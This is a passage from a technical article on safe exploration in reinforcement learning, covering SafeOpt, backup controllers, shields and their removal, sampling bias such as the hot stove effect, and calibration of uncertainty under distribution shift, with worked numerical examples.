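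Some of the improvement came from choices that were rare in the old log. The rule kept the condenser water's target temperature constant, while the agent usually chose a lower one. This made the cooling towers work harder but reduced the power the chillers needed. In the few closely matched situations that the researchers compared, total power use was lower at lower settings.

The savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the load was high, although the agent still did better than the rule. Luo and colleagues suggest that the agent has fewer options when equipment runs near its maximum capacity. If every machine has to run hard, dividing the work differently saves little. The same pattern could appear if the agent had learned less about high loads, but the pattern alone is not evidence of such a bias. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the agent's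 energy use at each load with the lowest possible for the plant.

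## Safe exploration methods and the behaviour they produce

The cooling agent could collect its own data, but only within limits that engineers had fixed in advance. Safe exploration methods let an agent work out more of the limits itself while it learns. Some start from a small region that people know to be safe and enlarge it step by step. Others put a shield between the agent and its environment. These methods prevent many accidents during training, but they also affect which policy the agent learns. The agent may miss a better option, or come to depend on a protection that somebody later removes.

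### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe region

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system without testing settings it classifies as unsafe, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They tried it on movie recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. In a later version, described in *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023), each setting a has an unknown reward f(a) and an unknown safety margin g(a). The setting is safe if g(a) is zero or more, and each test gives a noisy reading of both quantities.

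1. People supply a safe seed, which is one or more settings they already know to be safe. The seed can perform poorly. For a mobile robot, it could be a policy that barely moves the robot.

2. After each test, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for every setting. The standard deviation is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt calculates lower and upper bounds for both the margin and the reward:

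   l(a) = μ(a) − √β · σ(a)
   u(a) = μ(a) + √β · σ(a)

   The number β is large enough for all the bounds to hold together with high probability.

3. SafeOpt enlarges the safe set. It assumes that the margin cannot change faster than a known rate L, the Lipschitz constant, as the setting changes. It therefore certifies a new setting a′ if some setting a in the current safe set satisfies

   l(a) − L · |a − a′| ≥ 0

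   where l(a) is the lower bound on the margin.

4. SafeOpt chooses what to test next from two groups within the safe set. Maximisers are settings that could still turn out to have the highest reward. Expanders are settings where a good reading would certify something new. From both groups together, SafeOpt picks the setting with the widest gap between its bounds.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 until all these gaps are small and the safe set has stopped growing. It then recommends the setting with the highest lower bound on its reward.

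Suppose a network operator can set a dial from 0 to 10. The true safety margin is |a − 5| − 1, so only settings strictly between 4 and 6 are unsafe. The operator knows only that setting 1 is safe and that the margin changes by at most L = 2 per unit. If we ignore noise, a test at 1 gives a margin of 3, which certifies everything within 3/2 = 1.5 units, up to 2.5. A test at 2.5 gives a margin of 1.5 and certifies settings up to 3.25. A test at 3.25 extends the limit to 3.625. Each step covers half the remaining distance to 4, so SafeOpt's steps get smaller as it approaches the unsafe settings.

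Safety depends on the value of L. If the operator had assumed L = 0.5 instead of the true rate of 1, the first test would have certified every setting up to 7, including the unsafe ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that some popular variants calculate the safe set without L. They rely only on the confidence bounds, which can also be wrong.

SafeOpt can also waste tests. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), it expands the safe set in all directions, even those already known to be inferior, because it treats expansion and improvement as separate goals.

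### Two safe regions

SafeOpt guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that it never tests an unsafe setting and that, given enough tests, it finds a setting whose reward is within ε of the best in the safely reachable set. This set contains every setting SafeOpt could certify as safe by repeatedly expanding from the seed if it measured the margin to within ε. In the example with ε = 0.1, the set ends at about 3.9.

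Suppose the best reward below setting 4 is 0.6, while setting 8 has a reward of 0.9. SafeOpt then reaches only about 0.6, however many tests it runs. It cannot skip the unsafe settings, because a test certifies every setting within a certain distance. To certify setting 6 from the left, it would also have to certify setting 5, which is nearer but unsafe, and it never does that if the bounds and L are correct.

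The result depends on the seed. If the operator had also known that setting 9 was safe, SafeOpt would have explored the upper region and found the better setting. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that algorithms such as SafeOpt can start from a seed of any size, but their safe set isn't guaranteed to grow to include the best setting. The paper's own algorithm avoids this problem by requiring a more informative seed. For linear constraints, the number of safe settings the seed must contain grows only in proportion to the number of dials.

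This failure is milder than the one in the five-premise argument. The operator loses 0.3 of reward by leaving part of the range unexplored, but SafeOpt does not assume that setting 8 is bad or recommend anything dangerous. The loss becomes a mistake only if somebody reads "optimal" as "best of all safe settings".

The certificate also applies only to the conditions under which the tests were run. If the safety margin shrinks as traffic grows, a setting certified at night may be unsafe in the evening. The operator could treat load as a second variable and expand the safe set gradually towards higher loads, but would need to run tests as the load rises.

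### A backup controller

SafeOpt cannot cross the gap partly because it has no way to intervene once it has chosen a setting to test. A robot's engineers can often intervene, since a robot that is about to fall takes some time to reach the ground. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses that time to test settings outside the safe set.

GoSafe first runs ordinary SafeOpt from a fixed starting position. It then varies the starting position as well as the controller settings, and learns which settings keep the robot safe from which positions. This gives it a collection of backup controllers. Finally, it tries settings from anywhere in the range. If the robot reaches the edge of the region from which a backup can save it, GoSafe stops the test and switches to the backup. If the robot completes the test without needing a backup, GoSafe adds the setting to the safe set and explores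 around it. It can repeat an interrupted test once it has found more backups.

The researchers tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm that has to keep the pole upright. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started. GoSafe began its wider search after 20 tests of the first kind and 100 of the second. Most of the new settings triggered the backup, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region, and the pole never fell. A rival algorithm that only discouraged unsafe tests found a similar solution much faster. It needed 28 tests in one run, with 10 failures, and 18 in another, with 7 failures.

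The best setting in the second region was only slightly better than the best in the first, so the experiment shows that separate safe regions exist on real equipment, but not that missing one greatly reduces performance. Sukhija and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a seven-joint robot arm. They report separate safe regions there too, and their algorithm, GoSafeOpt, performed considerably better than SafeOpt. GoSafeOpt also needs less exploration than GoSafe to learn backups. A controller that completes a safe run can serve as a backup from every state it passed through, because what happens next depends only on the present state. GoSafe has to explore a grid of states, which Sukhija and colleagues consider impractical for all but the simplest systems.

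These methods need more than SafeOpt does.

- The program has to measure the system's state often enough to intervene, and the system must not move too far between measurements.
- A backup must exist before the system reaches danger. Baumann and colleagues guarantee that GoSafe finds the best setting only if that setting keeps the robot inside the largest region it can learn to recover from.
- In GoSafeOpt, safety has to depend on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. A limit on accumulated damage would not work, because the system could be safe before and after the switch and still exceed the total.

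A backup has to work faster than the failure it guards against, and a network operator may not have time to intervene. AT&T's 2024 outage reached every device within three minutes.

### A cautious agent that takes neither path

An agent can also confine itself without any hard limit on where it goes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small simulated maze called GuardedMaze, where the agent can reach its goal by a short path or a long one. The short path has a cost of 2 if no guard is present and 20 if there is one, while the long path always has a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5.

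If the guard appears 15% of the time, the average cost of the short path is

0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7

which is just within the limit. An agent that considers only the average therefore takes the short path. A risk-averse agent, which looks at the average cost of the worst 5% of attempts, should take the long path, because the short one costs 20 in those cases.

The researchers compared three agents, training each ten times. The first considered only average costs. The second used WCSAC, an existing risk-averse algorithm, and the third used ORAC, their modified version of WCSAC.

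| Chance of a guard | Average-cost agent | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The table shows how many runs ended with the agent taking the long path. The average-cost agent always took the short one, as expected. WCSAC sometimes got stuck and took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the cost of the long path, which kept the agent from exploring it. They did not measure the overestimate directly, but it would explain why the problem persisted, because an agent that avoids a path gets no experience that could correct its estimate. Underestimates are easier to correct because the agent takes the path and observes the higher cost.

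ORAC uses a separate policy for exploring. It trains several models of future rewards and costs and measures how much their predictions disagree. Where they disagree, it shifts its exploratory actions toward those whose reward could be higher and cost lower than the average prediction. The policy it is learning remains risk-averse. The separate exploration policy makes the agent more likely to try the long path and find that its cost is only 4.

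With ten runs per condition, chance may account for part of the difference, although ORAC did better at both settings. In early trials, agents did not explore the maze's long path enough, so the researchers placed a small extra reward in one corner to attract them.

The benefit was smaller in a simulation of a building with occasional power cuts, where the agent had to keep rooms comfortable and store electricity for emergencies. Both risk-averse agents stayed within the cost limit, and ORAC's average reward was −1,299, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC. During power cuts, the temperature was outside the comfort range 65% of the time with ORAC and 70% with WCSAC.

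ORAC is designed to produce a safe final policy, but it does not guarantee safety during training because it allows some risk in order to learn that policy. That risk may be reasonable in a simulator, but an operator who restricted exploration to protect customers could not accept it on a live network.

### Evidence that careful agents can learn well

Caution during training does not have to limit the final policy. Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER, an algorithm that explores boldly inside a learned model and falls back on a conservative policy in the real system. They prove that it approaches the best policy that respects the true safety limit, even if that policy looks too risky at first.

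The fallback helps the agent learn as well as stay safe. When the agent practises inside its model, a run ends where the fallback would take over in reality, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. If that estimate is 5, the agent has a reason to find a route that would earn 8 from the same point without triggering the fallback. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting situations its model predicts poorly. The resulting data make the model more certain, which lowers the estimated costs and lets the agent go further before the fallback intervenes.

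The theorem limits the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. Apart from a term that depends on how hard the system is to learn, the loss grows with the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the total loss is about ten times as large, so the average loss per episode is about a tenth of what it was. With high probability, the policy's expected total cost stays within the budget in every episode.

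In a hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It started with a policy trained in a simulator and continued learning on the real track, making 60 decisions a second. Over five repetitions, it ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. This is good evidence that a careful agent can improve on real equipment, but it doesn't establish how close the car came to the best possible driving, which was unknown.

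SOOPER avoids the problem of the two regions by limiting costs instead of confining the agent to certified settings. The agent may enter unfamiliar territory as long as the fallback can still keep the total cost within budget. The proof therefore requires that, from every state, the fallback's expected future cost be no higher than that of the best policy. It also requires that the designers know how fast the system's behaviour can change and that the model's uncertainty estimates be reliable. A fallback that an operator has tested only at night does not automatically meet these conditions in the evening. The method also assumes that learning happens in separate episodes with a reset after each, which is not the case in a working network.

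Murali and colleagues prove a more limited result for CoLSAFE-MDP, their algorithm for the Mars rover. After a finite period of exploration, the value of the learned policy satisfies

V ≥ V* − 2b / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and b is the accuracy to which the rover has estimated safety and reward. V* is the value of the best policy restricted to the safe space, not of the best policy overall. The loss is equivalent to at most 2b at every step. With the values in their experiments, b had to be greater than 0.08, so the guarantee allows for a loss of more than 0.16 per step.

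This restriction is less serious for a rover than for SafeOpt, because a rover couldn't use a better region anyway if every route to it crossed dangerous ground. The rover loses something only if a safe route exists and the algorithm fails to certify it, for example because the route is narrow and the assumed rate of change is too high.

The reward a learned policy earns can depend heavily on how many states the algorithm certifies as safe. In the simulation with Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP's learned policy had a mean reward of 0.98 per step, compared with 0.57 for the older algorithm, which certified far fewer states. The older algorithm also entered an unsafe state once. The paper reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for the older algorithm, but the 40 × 40 map has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure cannot be a simple count of cells. Both algorithms had the same terrain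 and the same ban on unsafe states, so much of the older one's shortfall came from its method rather than the ban.

### Training behind a shield

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose, then replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both use a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state even if the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

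In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested how an agent trained with a shield behaves without it, using a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield blocked turns that could lead to a collision within the next several moves.

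In the main experiment, agents received 10 points for an apple, 100 for a win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. These rewards encouraged risk-taking, because an agent had to get close to its opponent to cut the opponent off. The researchers trained four agents. One had no shield, and another had a shield that blocked any action with a collision risk above 1%. The other two had "informed" shields, which also gave the agent −100 points for every blocked action. One of these shields blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and the other blocked only those above 50%. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

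| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield at 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield at 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield at 50% | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents did better during training than the unshielded one. In games played without a shield, however, the agent trained with the ordinary shield failed to win 302, more than twice as many as the agent trained without one.

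The experiment meets all five premises of the argument. The shield kept some actions out of the training data. Those actions were worse than the permitted ones, which is why the shield blocked them. The agent misjudged them, but tests with the shield on did not reveal the error, since all four agents won between 906 and 925 games. The failures appeared once the agent could take the blocked actions.

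The results come from one game, and the researchers report a single figure for each kind of training, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But they found the same pattern when they tested the agents every 10,000 steps during training. A more cautious agent, which received no reward for cutting off its opponent, gave similar results on another map.

### Why blocked actions remain attractive

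A blocked action gives the agent no experience of its consequences. Suppose that a snake can turn left towards a nearby apple worth 10 points or take a longer route to another apple, worth 8 after discounting. The left turn has a 30% chance of ending in a collision that costs 100 points, so its true value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23

An unshielded agent learns not to turn left there after a few crashes. A shielded agent never makes the turn, but its neural network still estimates a value for it, perhaps close to 10, based on other corridors with apples in them. This mistake has no effect while the shield is on, but the agent turns left once the shield is removed. Offline learning produces the same extrapolation error, though here the agent was free to explore everything except the blocked actions, which it most needed to learn about.

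The shield can also encourage a riskier style of play. Könighofer and colleagues observed that the agents trained with shields in the main experiment concentrated on cutting off the other snake rather than avoiding it and eating apples. This strategy is sensible when the snake cannot crash, but dangerous otherwise.

Penalties for blocked actions helped only partly. The researchers suggest this is because the penalty comes too early. An unshielded agent loses points when it makes the move that causes the crash. With an informed shield, it loses points for a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, which makes the connection harder to learn. The penalty is also crude, because under the strict shield the agent loses 100 points whether an action has a 2% risk of collision or is certain to end in one.

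A post-shield can cause a different error. If the agent chooses to turn left and the shield makes it turn right, the reward that follows comes from the right turn. A program that records it as the result of turning left will learn that left is a good choice. Pranger and Könighofer warn that corrected actions can bias learning in this way. Recording the action the agent actually carried out avoids this error but still provides no information about the left turn.

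### Removing a shield gradually

An agent can learn to manage without a shield if it keeps learning while the shield is being removed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six simulated tasks in which the agent had incomplete information about its surroundings. In one, it had to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it was, and in another it had to escape a faster robot that it could see only at close range.

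Training lasted 5,000 episodes. Some agents never had a shield, some always had one, and others had one for the first 1,000 episodes. For this last group, the researchers then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
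|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues explain that when the shield is removed suddenly, an agent is "overly reliant on the effect of the shield". It remembers some good decisions but still has to learn which actions to avoid. When the shield is removed gradually, the agent occasionally takes an action that the shield would have blocked and receives the penalty. The shield still blocks most such actions, so the agent can correct its mistakes a few at a time.

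Even when the shield was removed suddenly, these agents had fewer violations than agents that had never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. Two differences between the experiments probably explain this. The Snake agents played their test games with fixed policies, while Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning for another 4,000 episodes. The six tasks were also much harder to learn without help. In the task with the faster robot, an agent that moved at random reached the exit about 1% of the time, so an unshielded agent rarely had a success to learn from. The shield prevented early failures and gave the agent more chances to reach the goal. Once the agent had found a good route, it could keep using that route without the shield.

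Gradual removal therefore controls exploration rather than avoiding it. It led to 27 violations during learning, so an operator needs a setting where violations are harmless, such as a simulator. On a live system, each would be one of the accidents the shield was meant to prevent.

### When the shield can stay on

The simplest response is to leave the shield in place. Könighofer and colleagues recommend this, and their results support it, because how an agent trained made little difference as long as it played with a shield. In terms of the five-premise argument, the agent may still have false beliefs about the blocked actions, but the shield prevents it from acting on them.

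Permanent shields can also produce better agents. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava. Shielded agents soon earned high rewards and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In another test, the agent had to reach a goal while an opponent tried to catch it. The shielded agent learned quickly, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

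However, a shield's protection depends on its model of the environment. Carr and colleagues' shields require a model of which events are possible, though not how likely each one is. If the model omits a possible event, such as a failure that occurs only under heavy load, the shield may permit an action that leads to it. An operator who builds the model from night-time observations could leave both the agent and its shield with the same incomplete information.

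A shield may also be too slow. Könighofer and colleagues calculated theirs during the game, while the snake was moving along a corridor towards the next junction. Looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead averaged less than a second but took about three in the worst case, and the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. The calculation also grows with the number of other agents nearby and the number of decisions in the period the shield examines. A shield that keeps up in quiet conditions could therefore fall behind at the peak, when more is happening and the agent has less time between decisions. The researchers recommend the method only where the agent can wait for the calculation to finish.

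Calculating the shield in advance avoids the delay but limits how large the problem can be. Könighofer and colleagues cite a similar case in which a shield that looked ten steps ahead took about six hours to compute. Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 software can handle only small state spaces because it has to list every state. A shield that looks only a few steps ahead also can't prevent the agent from entering a situation where every action is dangerous, and it can then only choose the least dangerous one.

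Some operators will want to remove a working shield because it is too strict. In Snake, the 1% shield sometimes kept the cautious agent away from apples that carried only a slight risk, which gave its opponent time to win. Carr and colleagues add that removing the shield lets engineers analyse the neural network more easily, without including the shield.

An operator who may have to run an agent without its shield should therefore first test it without the shield in a simulator that includes peak conditions. If the agent fails, the operator can gradually remove the shield in the simulator and let the agent learn from the consequences of its actions. For a shield that will stay on, the main question is what happens if it does not respond in time. A network agent could keep its configuration until the shield responds, provided that configuration is safe at the current load.

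## Biased estimates and misplaced confidence

According to premise 4, an operator won't find the error by comparing the agent's estimates with results held back from the same log, or by looking at how confident the agent's model is. If the agent stopped testing an option after a few bad results, the whole log makes that option look worse than it is. If the log covers only quiet hours, the model's confidence may be accurate for those hours but far too high for peak hours. The agent can correct an estimate that is too low by testing the option again, but more tests in quiet hours can't show whether its confidence is justified at the peak.

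### The hot stove effect

Suppose an agent tries configuration B on one busy evening, gets a bad result by chance, and goes back to A. It never learns that B usually does better. If the first result had been lucky, the agent would have kept using B, and later results would have corrected its overestimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. They used it to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risky and new options, without assuming that anyone is timid by nature.

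The size of the bias is easy to calculate in a simple case where an option's rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent tries the option once, tries it again only if the first reward is not negative, and then averages the rewards it received.

- In half of all cases the first result is positive, at 0.80 on average. The second result averages 0, so the estimate averages 0.40.
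- In the other half the first result is negative, at −0.80 on average, and the estimate stays there.

The average final estimate is therefore

0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.80 = −0.20

although the true value is 0. Five agents in eight end up with a negative estimate.

Holding back part of the log does not expose the bias. If the operator picks one result at random from each agent's log, those results also average −0.20, matching the biased estimates. An operator with many identical towers can reduce the bias by adding up all the rewards and dividing by the total number of tries. This pooled average approaches 0 as the number of towers grows, because each lucky tower contributes two results and each unlucky tower contributes one.

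The agent does not have to abandon the option altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that takes k results with average x̄₁, then takes n more, where n depends on x̄₁. If μ is the true mean, the average of all the results has the expected value

μ + k · Cov(x̄₁, 1/(k + n))

If a better start leads to more tests, 1/(k + n) falls as x̄₁ rises, so the covariance is negative and the estimate is too low. For example, if an agent starts with two results, then collects ten more when their average is positive but only one more when it is negative, the bias is −0.14. The bias grows in proportion to the noise, so it is largest for the noisiest options. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) proves a related result, that sampling bias can make epsilon-greedy agents act as if they were averse to risk, even though nobody programmed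 them to be.

The bias reverses direction if bad results lead to more testing. A team that repeats every test that went badly but accepts every good result immediately will overestimate its options.

Learners that use Bayes' rule avoid the bias on average, but most still end up pessimistic. In Denrell's simulation, the true means of the options averaged 0, and the learners knew this. Their beliefs also averaged 0, but between 53% and 58% of learners, depending on the noise, ended up with a belief below 0. These pessimists had fewer results, so their beliefs were only mildly negative and were balanced by the stronger beliefs of a smaller number of optimists.

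### Several options at once

An agent that compares options can underestimate all of them. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that every option's average is biased downward, or at best unbiased, under two conditions. The first is that better results from an option never make the agent less likely to choose it. The second is that when the agent passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Epsilon-greedy and a common version of UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, meet these conditions.

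In the simplest example in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019), an agent tries two options once each, then uses its third try on the one that did better, choosing option 1 if they tie. If both options succeed half the time, the observed success rate for option 1 averages 44% instead of 50%. The paper also reports a larger simulation with 10,000 runs of UCB, each with 200 tries across three options. On average, the estimates for all three options were too low.

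Averaged over all possible logs, each option's estimate is too low. Programs can still overestimate the option they choose, as in the previous sections, because the option with the highest average in any one log probably had some good luck, and which option that is varies from log to log.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, derive the bias in UCB's estimates over long runs. The bias is worst for options that tie for best. For two such options that each succeed half the time, the leading term of their formula puts it at about 7% of a standard error after 1,000 rounds and 5% after a million, so it is small but fades very slowly. The bias is also small for a clearly worse option, where the main problem is the lack of data. Exploring more reduces the bias, but halving it as a share of the standard error roughly quadruples the regret.

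A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the best record, has no such protection. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, where rewards had a standard deviation of 1, its bias was still about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds. An operator who bans further tests after one bad evening has a similar problem.

### Corrections and what they require

Nie and colleagues compared three corrections in short runs of 8 to 40 tries. The table's last column gives the mean squared error as a share of the plain average's.

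| Correction | Requirement | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Take two results each time, one to guide the next choice and one for the estimate | Planning before the experiment | 101–135% |
| Conditional maximum likelihood, which allows for the choices the agent made | A known selection rule and some added randomness | 40–99% |
| Weight each result by 1 / (probability of the choice) | Known probabilities, all above zero | 244–399% |

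The first correction removes the bias because the agent's decisions never depend on the results used in the estimate. This is not true if the data are split at random after the experiment. The second correction left between 2% and 18% of the original bias. The third is the inverse propensity scoring described earlier, which Nie and colleagues tested only with epsilon-greedy.

The worked example shows why the third correction is so noisy. The correction cannot work in the original example because the agent never tries again after a bad result. Suppose instead that it does so 10% of the time. The plain average is hardly better, at −0.18. Weighting brings the average estimate to exactly 0, but each of those rare second results counts ten times, which raises the estimate's standard deviation to 1.27, compared with 0.71 if the agent always made two tries.

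Weighted estimates may also fail to follow the normal curve that ordinary confidence intervals depend on. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, restore normality by giving less weight to periods in which the option was unlikely to be chosen. Their method still requires known, positive probabilities, and they point out that no method can reliably estimate an option that the agent tries only a limited number of times, however long the agent runs. UCB usually chooses without randomness, so probability weights are unavailable. Wang and colleagues suggest adding back the bias their formula predicts, which requires knowing the noise level and the number of options tied for best.

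Hadad and colleagues also assume that conditions stay the same throughout the experiment. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) simulates two options whose rewards both rise over 200 rounds. Simple probability weighting still appeared unbiased, while the adaptive weights gave noticeably wrong estimates. An operator whose traffic is growing should therefore prefer the simple weights, even though their estimates are noisy.

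### Why quiet hours cannot test confidence at the peak

The hot stove effect concerns an option's estimated value. Calibration concerns the model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, 90% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

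where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin, and 0.4 means that they differ by 40 percentage points on average.

Suppose a model predicts which configuration will do better, always with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time in quiet hours but only 40% at the peak. On held-out data from quiet hours, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, apart from noise. A second model that is equally confident but right 90% of the time at every hour gets the same score. Because the two models behave identically in quiet hours, no amount of test data from those hours can distinguish them.

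Recalibration doesn't solve this. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities, and sets T to fit held-back data. If those data come from quiet hours, T will fit quiet hours but may be wrong for busier ones.

### Calibration measured under shift

Researchers have measured the problem most thoroughly in image recognition, where they can degrade the test images and still know the right answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, adding artificial clouds, sensor noise or blur. On clean images, the models were right 84% of the time, with an average ECE of about 0.04. Under medium cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and average ECE rose to 0.40 for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for those pretrained on ordinary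 photographs. Almost all the models were overconfident.

Thick cloud hides the fields, so accuracy was bound to fall, but the models' confidence should have fallen with it. Calibration on clean images also barely predicted which models would do best on cloudy ones. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The usual remedies did little. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, changed the satellite group's ECE under medium cloud from 0.400 to 0.403. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions, as an operator might for human review, stopped improving accuracy as the damage grew. Replacing each model's last layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

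Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report more encouraging results in *Beyond Overconfidence*. They found that three recent types of image model were underconfident on familiar data. On a newly collected set of photographs, the ECE of these models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The shift made every model more confident relative to its accuracy, which offset the recent models' initial underconfidence. Recalibrating on familiar data removed that underconfidence beforehand. Under the most severe image damage, the ECE of one recent model, EVA, was 0.034 higher with recalibration than without it.

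Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner. Models that started from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Adding unrelated images to the recalibration data, about one for every ten familiar images, also improved the calibration of single models. But models that were better calibrated under shift were often worse calibrated on familiar data, so an operator who chose a model by its night-time score might reject the safer one.

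Language models also have difficulty judging how confident to be on questions unlike those they were trained on. *CALIBER* (2026) trains them on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Calibration also improved on two sets of questions from other fields, but the paper still describes calibration outside the training distribution as challenging.

These results show that no fixed rule can set how much confidence to subtract at the peak. They come from programs that label images or answer questions. The errors may be larger or smaller for an agent controlling a network or a cooling plant, because its choices affect what it sees next.

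### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

Several of the agents described earlier measure their uncertainty by how much the models in an ensemble disagree. This disagreement shows how sensitive the answer is to chance differences in data or training, but it does not reveal an error that all the models share.

In the queue from earlier, the mean time in the system is 1.25 minutes at load 0.2, 2.0 minutes at load 0.5 and 10 minutes at load 0.9. An analyst trains ten models, each a straight line fitted to its own noisy readings at the two lighter loads. If each reading has a standard error of 0.02 minutes, the ten predictions for load 0.9 centre on 3.0 minutes with a standard deviation of only 0.05. They are about 7 minutes too low, and more readings at the lighter loads would reduce their spread without correcting this error.

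An ensemble of different formulas would be more useful. The straight line, the parabola and the queue formula from earlier predict 3.0, 4.1 and 10 minutes at load 0.9, and that disagreement is a warning. Ensembles of neural networks with different starting weights fall somewhere in between. In the earlier slot-machine experiment, the ensemble was rightly much less certain about the machine missing from the log. But networks that have all learned to ignore a setting will all predict that changing it has no effect.

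The image studies are consistent with this. Lehmann and colleagues' ensembles consisted of five simple classifiers on top of the same frozen image model, so any change the clouds caused in that model's output affected all five. The ensembles helped somewhat under medium cloud, but for one image model the ensemble raised the ECE by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three separately trained models, often with different designs, and their ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

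### A Gaussian process with too long a length scale

SafeOpt and similar algorithms certify settings with a Gaussian process, whose stated uncertainty depends on a length scale ℓ. This is roughly the distance over which the model expects values to stay similar. In a common version, the assumed correlation between two points a distance d apart is

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

If ℓ is too long, the model treats distant readings as strong evidence and reports too little uncertainty.

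Suppose the operator counts a load as safe if the mean time in the system stays below 5 minutes. The safety margin is then 3.75 minutes at load 0.2 and 3.0 at load 0.5, but −5.0 at load 0.9. The operator fits a Gaussian process to the readings at loads 0.2 and 0.5, treating them as exact, and uses it to predict the margin at load 0.9. The model's prior for the margin has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 minutes. A load counts as certified if its predicted margin minus two standard deviations is above zero.

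| Length scale | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 | −6.4 | no |
| 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | yes |

With the longer scale, the model certifies as safe a load at which the mean time in the system is twice the limit. Fitting the length scale to the data makes this problem worse, because the margin hardly changes between the two quiet readings, so they are about 2.5 times as probable under the longer scale as under the shorter one. A program that tunes itself at night will tend to overestimate the safe load of a system whose performance changes little at low load but deteriorates suddenly near capacity.

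The operator can set a shorter length scale than the quiet data suggest, but this slows expansion. The operator has to base this choice on knowledge of the system, such as the server's capacity.

### Prediction intervals that allow for the shift

Conformal prediction gives a more direct guarantee because it holds even if the model is wrong. The operator measures the model's errors on held-out data and makes the prediction interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. A new outcome then falls inside the interval at least 90% of the time, if it comes from the same conditions as the held-out data.

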